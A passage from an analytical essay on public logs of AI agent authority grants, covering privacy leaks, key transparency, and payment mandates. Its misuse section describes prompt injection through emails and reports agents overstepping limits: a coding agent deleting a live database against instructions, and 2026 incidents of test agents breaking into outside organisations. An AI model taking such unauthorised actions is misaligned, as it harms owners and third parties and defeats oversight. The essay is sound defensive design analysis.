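The ceramics firm's log entry would help a thief choose a target. It names the firm's bank and mail provider, and shows that purchasing-01 reads the "Suppliers" folder and pays invoices of up to €500 until 30 December. A thief could email the firm a false invoice for €480, written to fool the agent rather than the owner. If the firm also let the agent order from its clay supplier's web shop, the entry would name the supplier, so the thief would know whose invoices to imitate.

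Thieves could also search the whole log for, say, every agent that can pay more than €5,000 at a time. Competitors could see which suppliers the firm used and when it changed its software.

The sixth premise is that log entries expose less about the principal than a record of actions would. This is true of the purchasing agent, whose entry leaves out 36,000 tool calls and the details of every invoice. But the comparison assumes that both records are public. If a firm keeps its action records private, a public grant log would let strangers learn more about it.

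### Sharif's privacy warnings

APKI agents have addresses such as `agent://bank.example.com/kyc/verification-agent/e5f6g7h8`, which names a department and a job. Sharif warns that these addresses can reveal how an organisation is structured and which agents it runs, and recommends random identifiers and generic names. A generic name wouldn't hide much about the purchasing agent, because the agent's scope would still show that it pays invoices. The generic name would also make it harder for the owner to recognise an alert.

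Sharif also warns that anyone can observe the capabilities and trust scores in the log. The scores could give readers a rough summary of an agent's conduct. A successful operation adds up to 2 points, a policy violation subtracts 10 to 25, and a security incident resets the score to zero. An idle agent typically loses 2 points an hour. Because agents renew their certificates every half hour, a reader could follow the score over time. If it fell from 80 to 60 between two certificates, idleness would explain only one point of the drop, so the fall would suggest that the agent had broken a rule.

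APKI certificates can also list the agent's model, its version and the framework that runs it. If someone published an attack on one version, thieves could search for agents running that version. A grant log could leave out scores and model details, but it would have to include the scope because monitors need to read it.

### A medical appointment

Suppose a patient lets an agent manage her appointments at a fertility clinic for three months. The public entry would contain her name, the clinic's booking system, permission to book and cancel appointments, and the dates of the grant. If the agent acted only four times, a record of those actions would add the appointment times, but the grant entry would already reveal the most sensitive fact, that she is a patient at a fertility clinic.

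In the essay *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) argues that an agent's interactions may reveal what a person wanted, the constraints they faced and the decisions they were willing to delegate. In her example, someone asks an agent to find a flight that accommodates a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. This request would reveal far more than a list of the airline websites they visited.

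Flanagan is mainly worried about services combining what they learn, not about public logs. But a grant whose scope includes the purpose and budget could put much of the same information in one log entry. A narrow scope improves security by limiting what a compromised agent can do, but it reduces privacy by revealing more to the public about what the principal is doing. For example, "book one appointment at this clinic before 30 November" reveals more than "manage my calendar".

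Replacing the patient's name with a hash of her email address wouldn't solve the problem. Anyone who knew the address could hash it and search for the result, and a thief could do the same with millions of addresses from a leaked list.

### Host names in certificate logs

Logging website certificates exposed things their owners hadn't expected, even though the certificates were always meant to be public. In *When Certificate Transparency Is Too Transparent*, Roberts and Levin note that the logs permanently publish everything in a certificate, including details that administrators included by accident. According to *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency logs, people can mine the logs for usernames, email addresses, business relationships and unreleased products.

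Much of this information comes from host names, such as "staging" in staging.example.com. Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues (2018) collected the names in all the logs for *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem*. They found 8.2 million uses of "cpanel", which points to a website's management page and could attract password attacks.

The researchers also used the logs to guess host names. They took words that were common under a particular ending, such as "git" under .tech, and added them to other domains with that ending. They tested 210.7 million combinations and, after allowing for domains that answer to any name, found 18.8 million new host names. Only 1.1 million of these were in a large existing list. Entries about some sites therefore helped expose others. Similarly, if a grant log showed that most small firms gave the same purchasing agent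 a €500 limit, a thief could guess the limit of a firm whose entry was hidden.

To see who was reading the logs, Scheitle and colleagues created 11 random host names and revealed them only by obtaining certificates. The first lookup of each name came between 73 seconds and about three minutes after it was logged. For nine of the 11 names, someone connected to the server within about two hours. One machine scanned 30 ports, probably looking for a way in.

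Kondracki, So and Nikiforakis, in *Uninvited Guests*, ran a larger version of this test over ten weeks from November 2021. Their 4,657 certificates attracted 1.5 million web requests from 31,898 addresses. The first request took 5.9 minutes to arrive on average, and the fastest took 12 seconds. They identified 105 malicious campaigns, some of which tried to steal data or exploit known weaknesses. Fewer than 2% of the addresses also appeared among the bots that scan the internet without using the logs, so logging had attracted mostly different visitors.

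Many of these visitors were probably harmless. Most went only to names that contained a trademark, such as "paypal-reviews", and typically made one request, as a company looking for phishing sites might do. The two experiments still show that strangers can act on a new entry within minutes, while the ceramics firm's owner might not read her monitor's email until the evening. Neither experiment measured how many real sites attackers broke into because of the logs.

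### Why redaction failed

Website owners asked for a way to log certificates without publishing full domain names. Stradling and Messeri (2017), in *CT Domain Label Redaction*, argued that publishing private host names was a potentially unnecessary leak, because people looking for suspect certificates mostly care about the registered domain. For example, the log could show `?.example.com` instead of `staging.example.com`.

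It was hard to decide how much of a name to hide. *Policy Discussion* (Sleevi, 2016) set out the options for Google's Chrome browser. With no limits on redaction, an authority could log `*.?.com`, and a monitor would learn nothing from it. Even `?.example.com` might be too vague, because different teams can run a company's website and its mail server, and neither team could tell which server the certificate was for. One compromise would have kept one more part of the name public, so an owner could hide "top" in top.secret.example.com but not "secret".

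In the discussion, Nick Lamb expected certificate authorities to misapply any redaction rule and asked whether full publication had caused any actual problems. Ben Laurie suggested letting domain owners decide how much to redact and ask for any certificate that hid too much to be revoked. But owners can object only if the log entry shows enough for them to recognise their domain.

Chrome decided in May 2016 not to recognise redacted certificates, as Sleevi (2016) explained in *Name Redaction*. He didn't rule out a design that would satisfy owners, authorities and the public. Symantec put its redacted entries in a separate log called Deneb, which Chrome didn't trust. Supporters tried again in 2017. A message in the CA/Browser Forum's *New RFC on CT Domain Label Redaction* argued that cars and baby monitors needed trusted certificates but shouldn't have their identity numbers published. Redaction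 was still a proposal when Chrome made logging mandatory for all new certificates in April 2018.

Hashing the hidden part of the name was not a simple solution. An early version of Stradling and Messeri's draft, on the IETF's website, would have published a hash that the owner could check against names she knew. A stranger could also check it against a list of common names. The draft mentions an alternative by Andrew Ayer that adds a random value to the hash and puts that value only in the finished certificate. Strangers then couldn't test their guesses, but neither could the owner if an attacker had the certificate. She might notice that an entry matched none of her own certificates, but she wouldn't know which server it was for.

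Some owners avoid the problem with a wildcard certificate, which covers every name directly under a domain, such as `*.example.com`. Lehle, Sattler and Zirngibl (2023) found in *Structure and Origin of CT Based Domain Lists* that 18.0% of the domains in a list taken from the logs were wildcards. The equivalent for an agent would be a very broad grant, which would hide the principal's purpose by giving the agent more authority than it needs.

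### A log of keys

Unlike redaction, which shows every reader the same incomplete entry, key transparency gives readers different answers depending on what they ask, with proof that the answers come from the same log. It was designed for encrypted messaging, where Alice's phone creates a key pair and the messaging provider gives her public key to her contacts. A dishonest provider could give Bob a false key and read his messages to Alice. A key transparency log records which public keys belong to which accounts, but not the messages themselves.

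McMillion and Linker (2026), in *Key Transparency Protocol*, describe a design that works broadly like this:

1. Alice's phone sends her public key to the provider. The provider puts her account name and the key's version number through a *verifiable random function* (VRF). This is like a hash function with a secret key, but it also produces a proof that the result is correct. The result determines where the entry goes in the log.
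2. At that position the provider stores a *commitment*, a hash of Alice's key and a random number. The commitment hides the key, but the provider can't later claim that it contained a different one.
3. The provider calculates a new root for the tree and adds the root and the time to a second, append-only tree.
4. When Bob looks up Alice, his app receives her key, the random number, the VRF proof and the hashes that connect her entry to the root. The app checks that they all agree.
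5. Alice's phone regularly looks up her account and compares the answer with the keys it created. It raises an alarm if it finds a key it doesn't recognise.
6. An outside auditor can check each change to the trees and sign the new root without seeing names or keys.

A stranger who downloads the tree sees only random-looking positions and commitments. He can't test a list of names against it because he doesn't have the provider's secret VRF key. He could still ask the provider about one name at a time, so the provider has to limit who can ask and how often. Someone who stole the key could find out which names were in the log, but the commitments would still hide what each entry contains.

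If the provider gives Bob a false key for Alice, it must either put that key in the tree, where Alice's phone will find it, or show Bob a different tree from the one Alice sees. Auditors and comparisons between users are meant to expose the second kind of cheating, as witnesses do for other logs.

### Proving that an entry is missing

Alice's phone also has to verify that it has seen her latest key. An ordinary Merkle tree can't prove that something is absent, so McMillion and Linker use a *prefix tree*, which arranges entries by the bits of their positions. Their example tree has entries at 00010, 00101, 10001, 10111 and 11011. A search for 01101 goes left at the top because the first bit is 0. It should then go right, but no entry starts with 01. The hashes around that empty branch prove that 01101 isn't in the tree.

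Each new key has a new version number. To prove that version 6 is the latest, the log shows that versions 0, 1 and 3 exist, that 7 doesn't, and then that 5 and 6 do. McMillion and Linker call these checks a *binary ladder*. The log can't use the same tree to prove to someone else that the latest version is 7.

In a tree with a billion entries, each of these proofs needs about 30 hashes of 32 bytes, or 960 bytes. The six proofs for version 6 would take about 6 kB. The real total would differ, because the proofs share some hashes but also need VRF proofs and data from the second tree.

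Each owner has to inspect only the updates that the log marks. The log sets a period within which owners should check, and marks roughly one update per period. Bob's app can rely on Alice having inspected the marked updates. In one form of the protocol, if her key is newer than the last marked update, his app has to keep checking it for a while.

### From CONIKS to the IETF drafts

Melara, Blankstein and colleagues introduced much of this approach in *CONIKS* (2015). Their system published a new tree at regular intervals, and each phone checked its owner's entry in every tree. They calculated that a phone would download less than 20 kB a day for these checks, even if the provider had billions of users.

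*SEEMless* (Chase, Deshpande et al., 2019) gives each version of a key its own position in the tree. A phone can then check its owner's whole key history in one request. The work this takes depends on how often the key has changed, not on how many trees the provider has published. Separate positions also prevent someone who once looked up Alice's key from using the same position to see when she changes it.

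In 2023, WhatsApp, which has more than two billion users, introduced a key directory based on this line of work. Apple added an optional system called Contact Key Verification to iMessage that December. These deployments suggest that private lookup can work for a very large service, at least when each account has only a few keys.

The IETF is working on a common standard for key transparency. *Key Transparency Architecture* (McMillion, 2026) defines the security properties and gives advice on using the method in several kinds of application. The IETF working group's document page, *Key Transparency (keytrans)*, listed the April version of that draft as having the group's consensus. The protocol itself was still a working-group draft at version 06, dated 2 November 2026.

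### Private lookup for grants

McMillion and Linker's log can store any kind of data, so it could hold grants instead of keys. Suppose the ceramics firm has made seven grants, numbered 0 to 6. Its software regularly checks the log for the latest number. If another issuer creates a grant in the firm's name, the log's response must include proof that number 7 exists. The firm can then open the entry, see that it permits payments of €5,000, and object.

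The bank needs to check only the grant that an agent presents. The agent could send the bank the grant, the random number for the commitment and the proofs, and the bank could verify them without asking the log. The bank would also need recent proof that the grant hasn't been revoked. The simplest way to provide this is probably to give each grant its own status entry, under a random number that the bank learns from the credential. The bank could then check for a revocation without opening the firm's other grants, although the proofs would show roughly how many grants the firm had made.

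| Reader | Public grant log | Private lookup |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | Every grant in its name | Every grant in its name, after proving its identity |
| The bank | Every grant by anyone | The grant presented to it, and roughly how many the firm has made |
| A thief or an outside researcher | Every grant by anyone | How fast the log is growing |
| The log operator | The same as everyone else | Every grant by anyone |

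The last row describes a problem that messaging mostly avoids. A messaging provider already knows its users' public keys, so it learns nothing new by running the log. An operator that held grants from all forty of the bank's issuers would know which clinics people used and how much each company's agents could spend. Each issuer could instead run its own log, but the firm would then have to check forty logs, including those of issuers it had never dealt with. Services could limit the number by accepting grants from only a few logs.

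The operator would also have to decide who may read the firm's entries. In messaging, someone who knows Alice's phone number can usually get her public key, which does little harm, but someone who knows a patient's name shouldn't be able to get a list of her clinics. The operator therefore needs a reliable way to identify each principal. Even then, a thief who took over a principal's account could read all her grants. A public log doesn't have this weakness because it has no private entries.

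Timing also matters more for grants than for keys. Bob's app can warn him later about a false key, but the bank can't take back a payment so easily. If owners check the log once a day, the bank might have to delay large payments under a new grant until the next check.

### What outsiders could no longer find

Outsiders found Fina's false certificates for 1.1.1.1 by reading public logs. With private lookup, only Cloudflare could have found them, and its monitor wasn't sending alerts about IP addresses. Scheitle and colleagues used simple searches of certificate logs to find more than 126,000 possible phishing domains, including 63,000 that imitated Apple's. If grants were private, researchers couldn't search them for a malicious agent with many victims. An auditor couldn't help them either, because it checks only that the operator has updated the log correctly.

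The principal's own device would have to do most of the checking. If the patient's phone is switched off for three weeks, nobody else checks her grants. Malware on the phone could hide the alarm. She could pay a monitor to check for her, but she would have to let it see every grant, whereas a monitor of a public log needs no special access.

Each public log entry could also show the agent's publisher, its web address and a standard scope such as "book appointments", and hide the principal and the service behind cryptographic commitments. Researchers could then look for a suspicious publisher across thousands of grants and ask the operator to warn the principals. The thief would learn that somebody had a purchasing agent with a €500 limit, but not that it was the ceramics firm.

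This protection would depend on many grants having the same values in their public fields. Thousands of firms might allow payments of up to €500, but an unusual limit or a folder named after a product could identify a single firm. An agent made for a single clinic would reveal the clinic even if the log hid its name. The log would have to keep such entries entirely private or describe them more vaguely, and either choice would leave researchers with less to search.

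### Thousands of grants

A messaging account has a few keys that rarely change, while the large company with 10,000 new grants a month would have 120,000 grants after a year. The cryptography would still be practical, since proving the latest number would take 34 lookups, totaling about 33 kB in a tree with a billion entries.

Judging the grants would be much harder. Alice's phone can recognise every key it created, but the company's software would find unmatched grants whenever employees connected agents on their own, and somebody would have to ask about each one.

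## Misuse within the granted scope

Suppose the ceramics firm's grant is genuine, the owner has read the log entry, and the bank enforces every limit in it. The purchasing agent can still make twenty payments of €499 to a supplier that doesn't exist. Each payment is under the €500 limit and the grant sets no total, so the firm loses €9,980. The log entry remains correct and unchanged throughout. This is *misuse within scope*, a harmful or unwanted act that a valid grant permitted. It is the main limitation of logging grants without actions.

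### Five causes of the same loss

| Cause | How the twenty payments come about | What the grant log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Text in an email redirects the agent to the false supplier | The owner's grant |
| Agent error | The agent mistakes twenty advertising offers for invoices | The owner's grant |
| Stolen credential | A thief with the agent's credential and key orders the payments | The owner's grant |
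| Harmful principal | The firm invented the supplier to hide profits from the tax office | The owner's grant |
| Break-in | An agent gets into the bank's payment system without a credential | Nothing about the payments |

In the first three cases, the firm would want to object, but no new log entry alerts it. In the fourth, the monitor's emails go to the wrongdoer. The break-in leaves no log entry, and nobody would notice that one is missing because the bank never asked for a credential.

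Burls calls the same limit the most important security consideration for MTAC, the batch-issued agent certificate, because "declared scopes are not proof of behaviour." Zhao (2026) similarly argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that an auditor needs a record of the run to know what an agent did, because its configuration shows only what it could do. In Zhao's example, a firm's settings let an agent email any domain. An auditor can tell from the settings that the agent had more freedom than its task required, but not whether it sent anything improper in March.

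After a loss, investigators can still use the log entry to see that the purchasing agent's credential worked at one bank and one mail provider, so they know where to start.

### Hidden instructions

A language model receives both its principal's instructions and the documents it works on as text, and it can mistake one for the other. Someone who can put text in front of an agent may therefore be able to redirect it, which researchers call *prompt injection*. The purchasing agent is exposed to this risk because it reads email from outside the firm all day.

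*Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025) reports Anthropic's tests of prompt injection attacks on a version of Claude that operates a web browser. The attacks succeeded in 23.6% of the tests without new safety measures and 11.2% with them. Three months later, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) reported that strong attacks succeeded against the new model in about one in twenty single attempts. When the attacker could try ten times, the rate rose to about a third. The two tests used different attacks, so they don't measure progress from one model to the next. Developers have since released stronger models, which may resist attacks better.

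The second result matters more for the ceramics firm, because a stranger can email it as often as he likes. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is only 1%, the attacker has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in seventy attempts. He could also email a thousand firms once each and expect about ten successes. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists one email will often resist similar ones, but a low success rate per attempt doesn't protect an agent that strangers can contact freely.

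A successful attack leaves the grant unchanged. The agent uses its own key and credential, so even a bank that checks both will accept the payment order.

### Errors with valid permission

Agents also cause harm when nobody is attacking them. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who had told it to make no changes without his approval. Fortune's *AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database in 'catastrophic failure'* (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives.

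A grant log would have shown that Lemkin's agent could change the database, which he already knew. The important limit, the freeze on changes, existed only as an instruction to the agent. If Lemkin had instead withdrawn the agent's write access during the freeze, the deletion would have failed and the log would have recorded the withdrawal. Some errors of this kind therefore come from missing limits on the grant. Replit responded with a similar measure when it began separating development databases from live ones.

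Other errors are harder to prevent by setting limits in the grant. The owner wants the agent to pay for goods that the firm ordered and received, but the bank can check only the amount, the payee and the date. If the agent mistakes an advertising offer for an invoice, the bank sees an ordinary payment order.

### Salesloft Drift

The best-documented case of stolen credentials involves Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, let customers connect it to their Salesforce databases through OAuth. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing code, between March and June 2025. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud systems and stole the OAuth tokens for customers' connections.

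*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thieves used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched the data for passwords and access keys. On 9 August they also used tokens from a separate Drift connection to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. A Google analyst told CyberScoop that over 700 organisations might be affected.

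Cloudflare, one of the victims, published a timeline of the theft (Cloudflare, 2025). The thieves first logged in with the Drift connection's credential at 22:14 UTC on 12 August. Over the next few days they counted records and studied how the support team worked. On 17 August they exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes and deleted the export job 24 seconds later. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs. It found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text, replaced them, and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

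A grant log would have listed Cloudflare's approval of Drift throughout. The approval was genuine, Drift was a well-known product, and neither the holder nor the scope of the grant had changed. An alert on the day Cloudflare connected the chatbot would have been a false alarm, and the log would have had no new entry to trigger another on 12 August.

The log might have helped on 20 August, when Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens. If the issuers had logged this as a withdrawal of the grants, anyone could have seen hundreds of companies lose the same application's access on one day. In its notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift but didn't mention stolen tokens, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Cloudflare heard about the theft on 23 August, but a public log could have given it a strong hint three days earlier, along with a list of other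 companies to warn. The thieves had finished with Cloudflare on 17 August, so the hint would only have left them less time to use what they had found.

Binding Drift's stored tokens to a key would have made them harder for thieves to use, though perhaps not by much. Anyone who copies an MTAC credential can use it unless the service requires proof that the presenter has the key. Even then, Burls notes, the proof doesn't show that the presenter is the agent named in the credential. Thieves who could read Drift's tokens might also have found the keys on the same systems.

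### Harmful principals and break-ins

When the principal intends the harm, the log can serve as evidence against the principal. If the log contained the ceramics firm's signed grant, the firm couldn't easily tell the tax office that its agent had acted without authority. But the entry would look like one from any honest firm that pays invoices, so an inspector couldn't use it to decide whom to investigate.

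A log of authority grants would not cover the 2026 break-ins by AI companies' own agents. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Hugging Face had not authorised any of them. OpenAI had presumably permitted them to use the test environment, and a log could have listed that permission, but it would have had no entry for Hugging Face's systems.

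The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A log entry naming the permitted targets might have helped to show that these organisations weren't among them, but someone would first have had to discover the breach by other means. If an intruding agent obtains a working credential, the log shows the rightful holder's grant, as in the Drift case.

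### Making the grant narrower

Defenders of grant logging can answer that the twenty payments succeeded because the grant was too loose. If it had allowed at most €1,000 a month to any one payee, the bank would have paid the false supplier twice, €998 in all, and refused the third order. The bank could have enforced that limit without knowing whether an email, a mistake or a thief had caused the orders.

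OAuth already has a way to express such limits. An ordinary scope is a short string, such as `payments`. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) lets the agent ask for something more specific by sending a structured description. The standard defines a few common fields and leaves the rest to each service, so a bank could design a request like this:

```
{
  "type": "invoice_payment",
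  "actions": ["pay"],
  "payee": "Westerwald Clay",
  "maximum_per_payment": "500.00 EUR",
  "maximum_per_month": "1500.00 EUR"
}
```

The owner approves these details instead of a general permission to make payments, and the bank enforces them. A log entry could contain the same fields.

Narrow limits would also have helped against the Drift thieves. Cloudflare used the chatbot to let website visitors contact the company, yet its credential could be used to export the text of every support case. A grant that only allowed Drift to create new cases might have covered most of what the chatbot needed to do. Cloudflare now recommends that companies give each outside application the least access it needs and restrict the internet addresses from which it can connect.

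A narrow grant doesn't stop a harmful principal, because the principal chooses the limits. It also doesn't stop an agent that breaks in, or a false invoice that satisfies every limit. If the payee list contains only names, an attacker could send an invoice with the name of the firm's real clay supplier and a different bank account.

### Signed payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) builds narrow grants into online shopping through signed documents called *mandates*. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Each can be *open*, setting conditions for a future purchase, or *closed*, authorising one particular purchase.

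AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how an agent shops while its user is away. If the ceramics firm used it to buy glaze, the steps would be these:

1. The agent drafts open mandates with conditions, such as which merchants it may use and the most it may spend.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code without a language model, shows the conditions to the owner. She confirms her identity and signs.
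3. The signed mandates contain the agent's public key, so that another agent can't use them. They should expire as soon as the task allows.
4. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a description of it.
5. The agent signs closed mandates for this basket and its price.
6. The merchant checks the basket against the owner's conditions, and the payment companies check the payment. Both use fixed code rather than a language model.
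7. The merchant and its payment processor return signed receipts that record whether they accepted or rejected the mandates.

AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, which also helps against hidden instructions. An email containing them might cause the agent to sign a closed mandate for a fake supplier. If the owner's open mandate named only other payees, the payment companies would reject the closed mandate before any money moved, even if nobody was monitoring the log.

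The conditions on a grant can be quite exact. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a user can limit the payees, the amount of each payment, the total budget, the dates and how often the agent may pay. One sample mandate permits one pair of shoes, red or blue, with a specific pair of socks. The merchant would reject a basket that had both the red and the blue shoes, or shoes without the socks.

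Some conditions can't be checked from the mandate alone. To enforce a total budget, the payment companies have to record what the agent has already spent. AP2 also forbids the agent from presenting a second open mandate until it has received a rejection for the first, so that it can't approve several baskets for one task. But this rule relies on the agent to comply, and the agent is the one party that AP2's design assumes may misbehave. A redirected agent could ignore the rule unless the companies that receive the mandates keep their own records.

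The owner must also approve the right conditions. The agent must state its interpretation of her request, which she can correct on the trusted surface. If she approves the wrong product number, everyone downstream will enforce it.

AP2 might also make it easier to persuade services to refuse unlogged grants. Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for signing in. According to the FIDO Alliance, members from Mastercard and Visa chair the working group developing the payment specifications. Card networks could impose a rule against unlogged grants on many banks and shops at once. In AP2, the parties to a purchase hold the mandates and receipts and can produce them in a dispute, but the specification doesn't include a public log.

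### From a grant log to an action log

Each narrower grant covers fewer actions, so the agent needs more of them. If an agent performs *A* actions and each grant covers *n* of them on average, the log gains

*A* / *n*

entries. The purchasing agent makes 36,000 tool calls in 90 days. If each of its 20 daily sub-agents checks a different invoice, the firm also handles 1,800 invoices in that time. Assuming it has 40 suppliers, the log would grow like this:

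| A new grant for | Tool calls per grant | Entries in 90 days | What the public could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole job | 36,000 | 1 | The bank, the mail provider and the €500 limit |
| Each supplier | 900 | 40 | The firm's list of suppliers |
| Each invoice | 20 | 1,800 | The payee, amount and date of nearly every payment |
| Each tool call | 1 | 36,000 | Nearly everything the agent was about to do |

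By the third row, the log is a public record of the firm's purchases. This makes the sixth premise, that a grant log exposes less than a record of actions, false or nearly false.

AP2 has two kinds of mandate, open and closed. An open mandate is a grant in the ordinary sense, and one could cover a year of monthly payments. A closed Payment Mandate must state the payee, the amount and the payment method, so a log of closed mandates would be a log of payments. When the user is present, AP2 needs no open mandate because she approves the finished basket herself. Her grant then covers a single purchase, so logging it would publish the same facts as logging the purchase.

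Publishing even the open mandates would undo some of the privacy AP2 provides. Under AP2, the agent shows each company only the conditions that company needs to check. If the owner allows ten merchants, the one that makes the sale can verify that it is on the list without seeing the other nine. A readable log entry would show all ten to everyone.

In Zhao's email example, a firm's policy requires a person to approve a grant for each email with an attachment that it sends outside the firm, and the grant must name the recipient and contain a hash of the file. In one of the constructed records, the authorization server logs an approval at 10:02:11 and the mail gateway delivers the message at 10:02:15. If the firm published its grants, strangers could read each recipient's name, in this case four seconds before the email arrived. The policy lets one grant list several documents for the same recipient,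 which reduces the number of entries but still reveals whom the firm writes to.

Hashes would hide some of this. In AP2, a payment mandate refers to the basket by its hash, and merchants must sign baskets with a method that adds randomness, which prevents outsiders from guessing the contents. If a log published only these hashes, outsiders would see how many purchases the firm made and when, but not what it bought. A monitor would need the firm's own records to interpret the hashes.

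A log of single-action grants would also prove less than an action log of the same size. An entry shows that someone permitted a €480 payment, but not that the bank made it, which is why AP2 needs separate receipts. The firm would still publish almost as much about itself as it would in an action log.

Somebody also has to approve 1,800 grants. If the owner does it, she has to make 20 decisions a day and may approve bad requests as readily as the people in Yan's experiment did. If the agent approves them under a broader standing grant, a hidden instruction that makes it redirect the payment will also make it approve the grant. The extra entries would then record the agent's decisions, and the owner's original limits would again be the only protection.

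### Where a separate entry is worthwhile

A grant can set narrow limits without requiring frequent log entries. The monthly limit of €1,000 per payee adds one field to the existing entry, and the bank can apply it to all 1,800 invoices without anyone publishing them. The firm reveals one more fact about itself, but the limit cuts the loss from €9,980 to €998. AP2's standard conditions include a total budget but apparently no budget for each payee, though others can define new conditions. Limits of this kind improve a grant log with the least overhead, because their number doesn't depend on how many actions the agent takes.

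A separate grant makes more sense for a few large payments. Suppose the firm also lets the agent handle bigger purchases, and its 1,800 invoices total €120,000. Twelve of them, for clay deliveries and kiln parts, make up half of that. Requiring a separate grant for each payment over €2,000 would add 12 entries to the log, and those grants would cover €60,000. The owner would make about one decision a week, and she would probably know whether the firm had ordered a €5,000 delivery of clay. Covering the other half would take 1,788 more entries, for payments of about €34 each.

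An attacker would keep each payment under the threshold for separate grants, as with the twenty payments of €499. The threshold therefore has to come with a limit on the total paid to each payee, and preferably one on the total paid to all new payees, since an attacker could invent twenty suppliers instead of one.

The same approach could work for other rare acts with serious consequences. A support chatbot seldom needs to export every case a company has ever handled, and a coding agent seldom needs to delete a live database. If Salesforce had required a fresh approval for any bulk export, the Drift thieves couldn't have taken Cloudflare's cases in three minutes with a standing token. They could still have copied the cases through smaller queries, but more slowly, giving Cloudflare more time to notice. If Lemkin's coding agent had needed a separate grant to delete live data, it would have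 had to ask him first.

In these cases the service's refusal prevents the harm, and a private approval would work just as well at that moment. The public entry helps when the approval is wrongful, for example because a thief has taken over the account that gives approvals. The entry must then appear before the payment, not up to 24 hours later, so the bank would have to hold a large payment until the entry was logged and the firm had had time to object. The firm could accept that delay for a pallet of clay, but not for an urgent purchase.

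A competitor could still learn from twelve readable entries when the firm bought kiln parts and from whom. Each entry could instead show that the firm had approved a payment of over €2,000 and hide the payee and exact amount in a cryptographic commitment. The firm's monitor could open the commitment and compare these details with the order, while the competitor would learn only that the firm had made twelve large purchases.

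## What logging every action adds and costs

When the purchasing agent pays €499 twenty times to a supplier that doesn't exist, a grant log records none of the payments, but an action log records all twenty. Anyone who reads a few of those entries in a row will probably ask who the supplier is. The case for recording actions is therefore strong, and one of the 2026 proposals describes what a full set of records would contain.

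### Four kinds of record

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose that everyone involved in an agent's work keep records in a common format. The user's software, the agent and each outside service record their own part, and an auditor joins the parts later. There are four types of record, shown here with the ceramics firm's €340 glaze invoice:

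| Record type | What it captures | Example | Would a grant log keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Instructions, replies, approvals and refusals | The owner tells the agent to pay supplier invoices as they arrive | No |
| Authorization transition | Changes in what the agent may do | The owner approves the agent on 1 October and withdraws the grant on 12 November | Yes |
| Delegation | Authority that one party gives another, with its limits | The agent lets a sub-agent read two emails | Only the owner's own grant, unless sub-delegations are logged |
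| Action | An operation, at the point where it took effect | The bank pays €340 | No |

Each record has its own identifier, the identifier of the event that led to it (its "parent"), and a trace identifier that it shares with every other record from the same piece of work. For the €340 payment, the parent would be the owner's instruction. The agent passes these identifiers in its access token or with its requests, so no central system has to work out which records belong together.

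Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample records are only placeholders, but they show how useful the links could be. Three of them share one trace. At 10:00 an agent creates a calendar event. At 10:01 it gives a sub-agent permission to send email. At 10:02 the user widens the agent's permission from reading the calendar to reading and writing. The agent therefore appears to have written to the calendar two minutes before it was allowed to, and to have passed on an email permission that no record shows it had. This is presumably an accident of the examples, and a real agent might have held another grant. But an investigator would ask about both events first, and a log of the user's grants would contain only the 10:02 approval, which looks normal.

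The links are also useful when several companies' agents share a task. In one of the draft's examples, a user asks for a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. All three agents may have had valid authority. To claim a refund, she needs to know which of them left out the word "cheap", and she can only find out by comparing what each agent was asked with what it passed on.

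The architecture is for finding out afterwards what happened. Kühlewind and Birkholz leave open whether the same records could also be used to block an agent in real time.

### Standing at the IETF

The architecture is an individual Internet-Draft, last revised on 7 September 2026. In May, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session aimed at forming a working group (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft backed the request, which gave an expected attendance of about 100. The IETF declined the request on 6 July.

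The subject did get a 90-minute session at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, and Flanagan mentions the session among the meeting's discussions of agent identity. The agenda excluded presentations of draft solutions. Its longest item was a half-hour open discussion of the effort's scope and charter, the document that defines a working group's task. So in November the participants were still discussing what to standardise, and none of the four record formats was close to becoming a standard.

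### What action records catch

Suppose a thief copies the purchasing agent's credential and key, then orders payments from his own computer. The bank records the payments, but the agent's records don't contain them. Comparing the two sets of records would expose the theft even if every payment looked ordinary.

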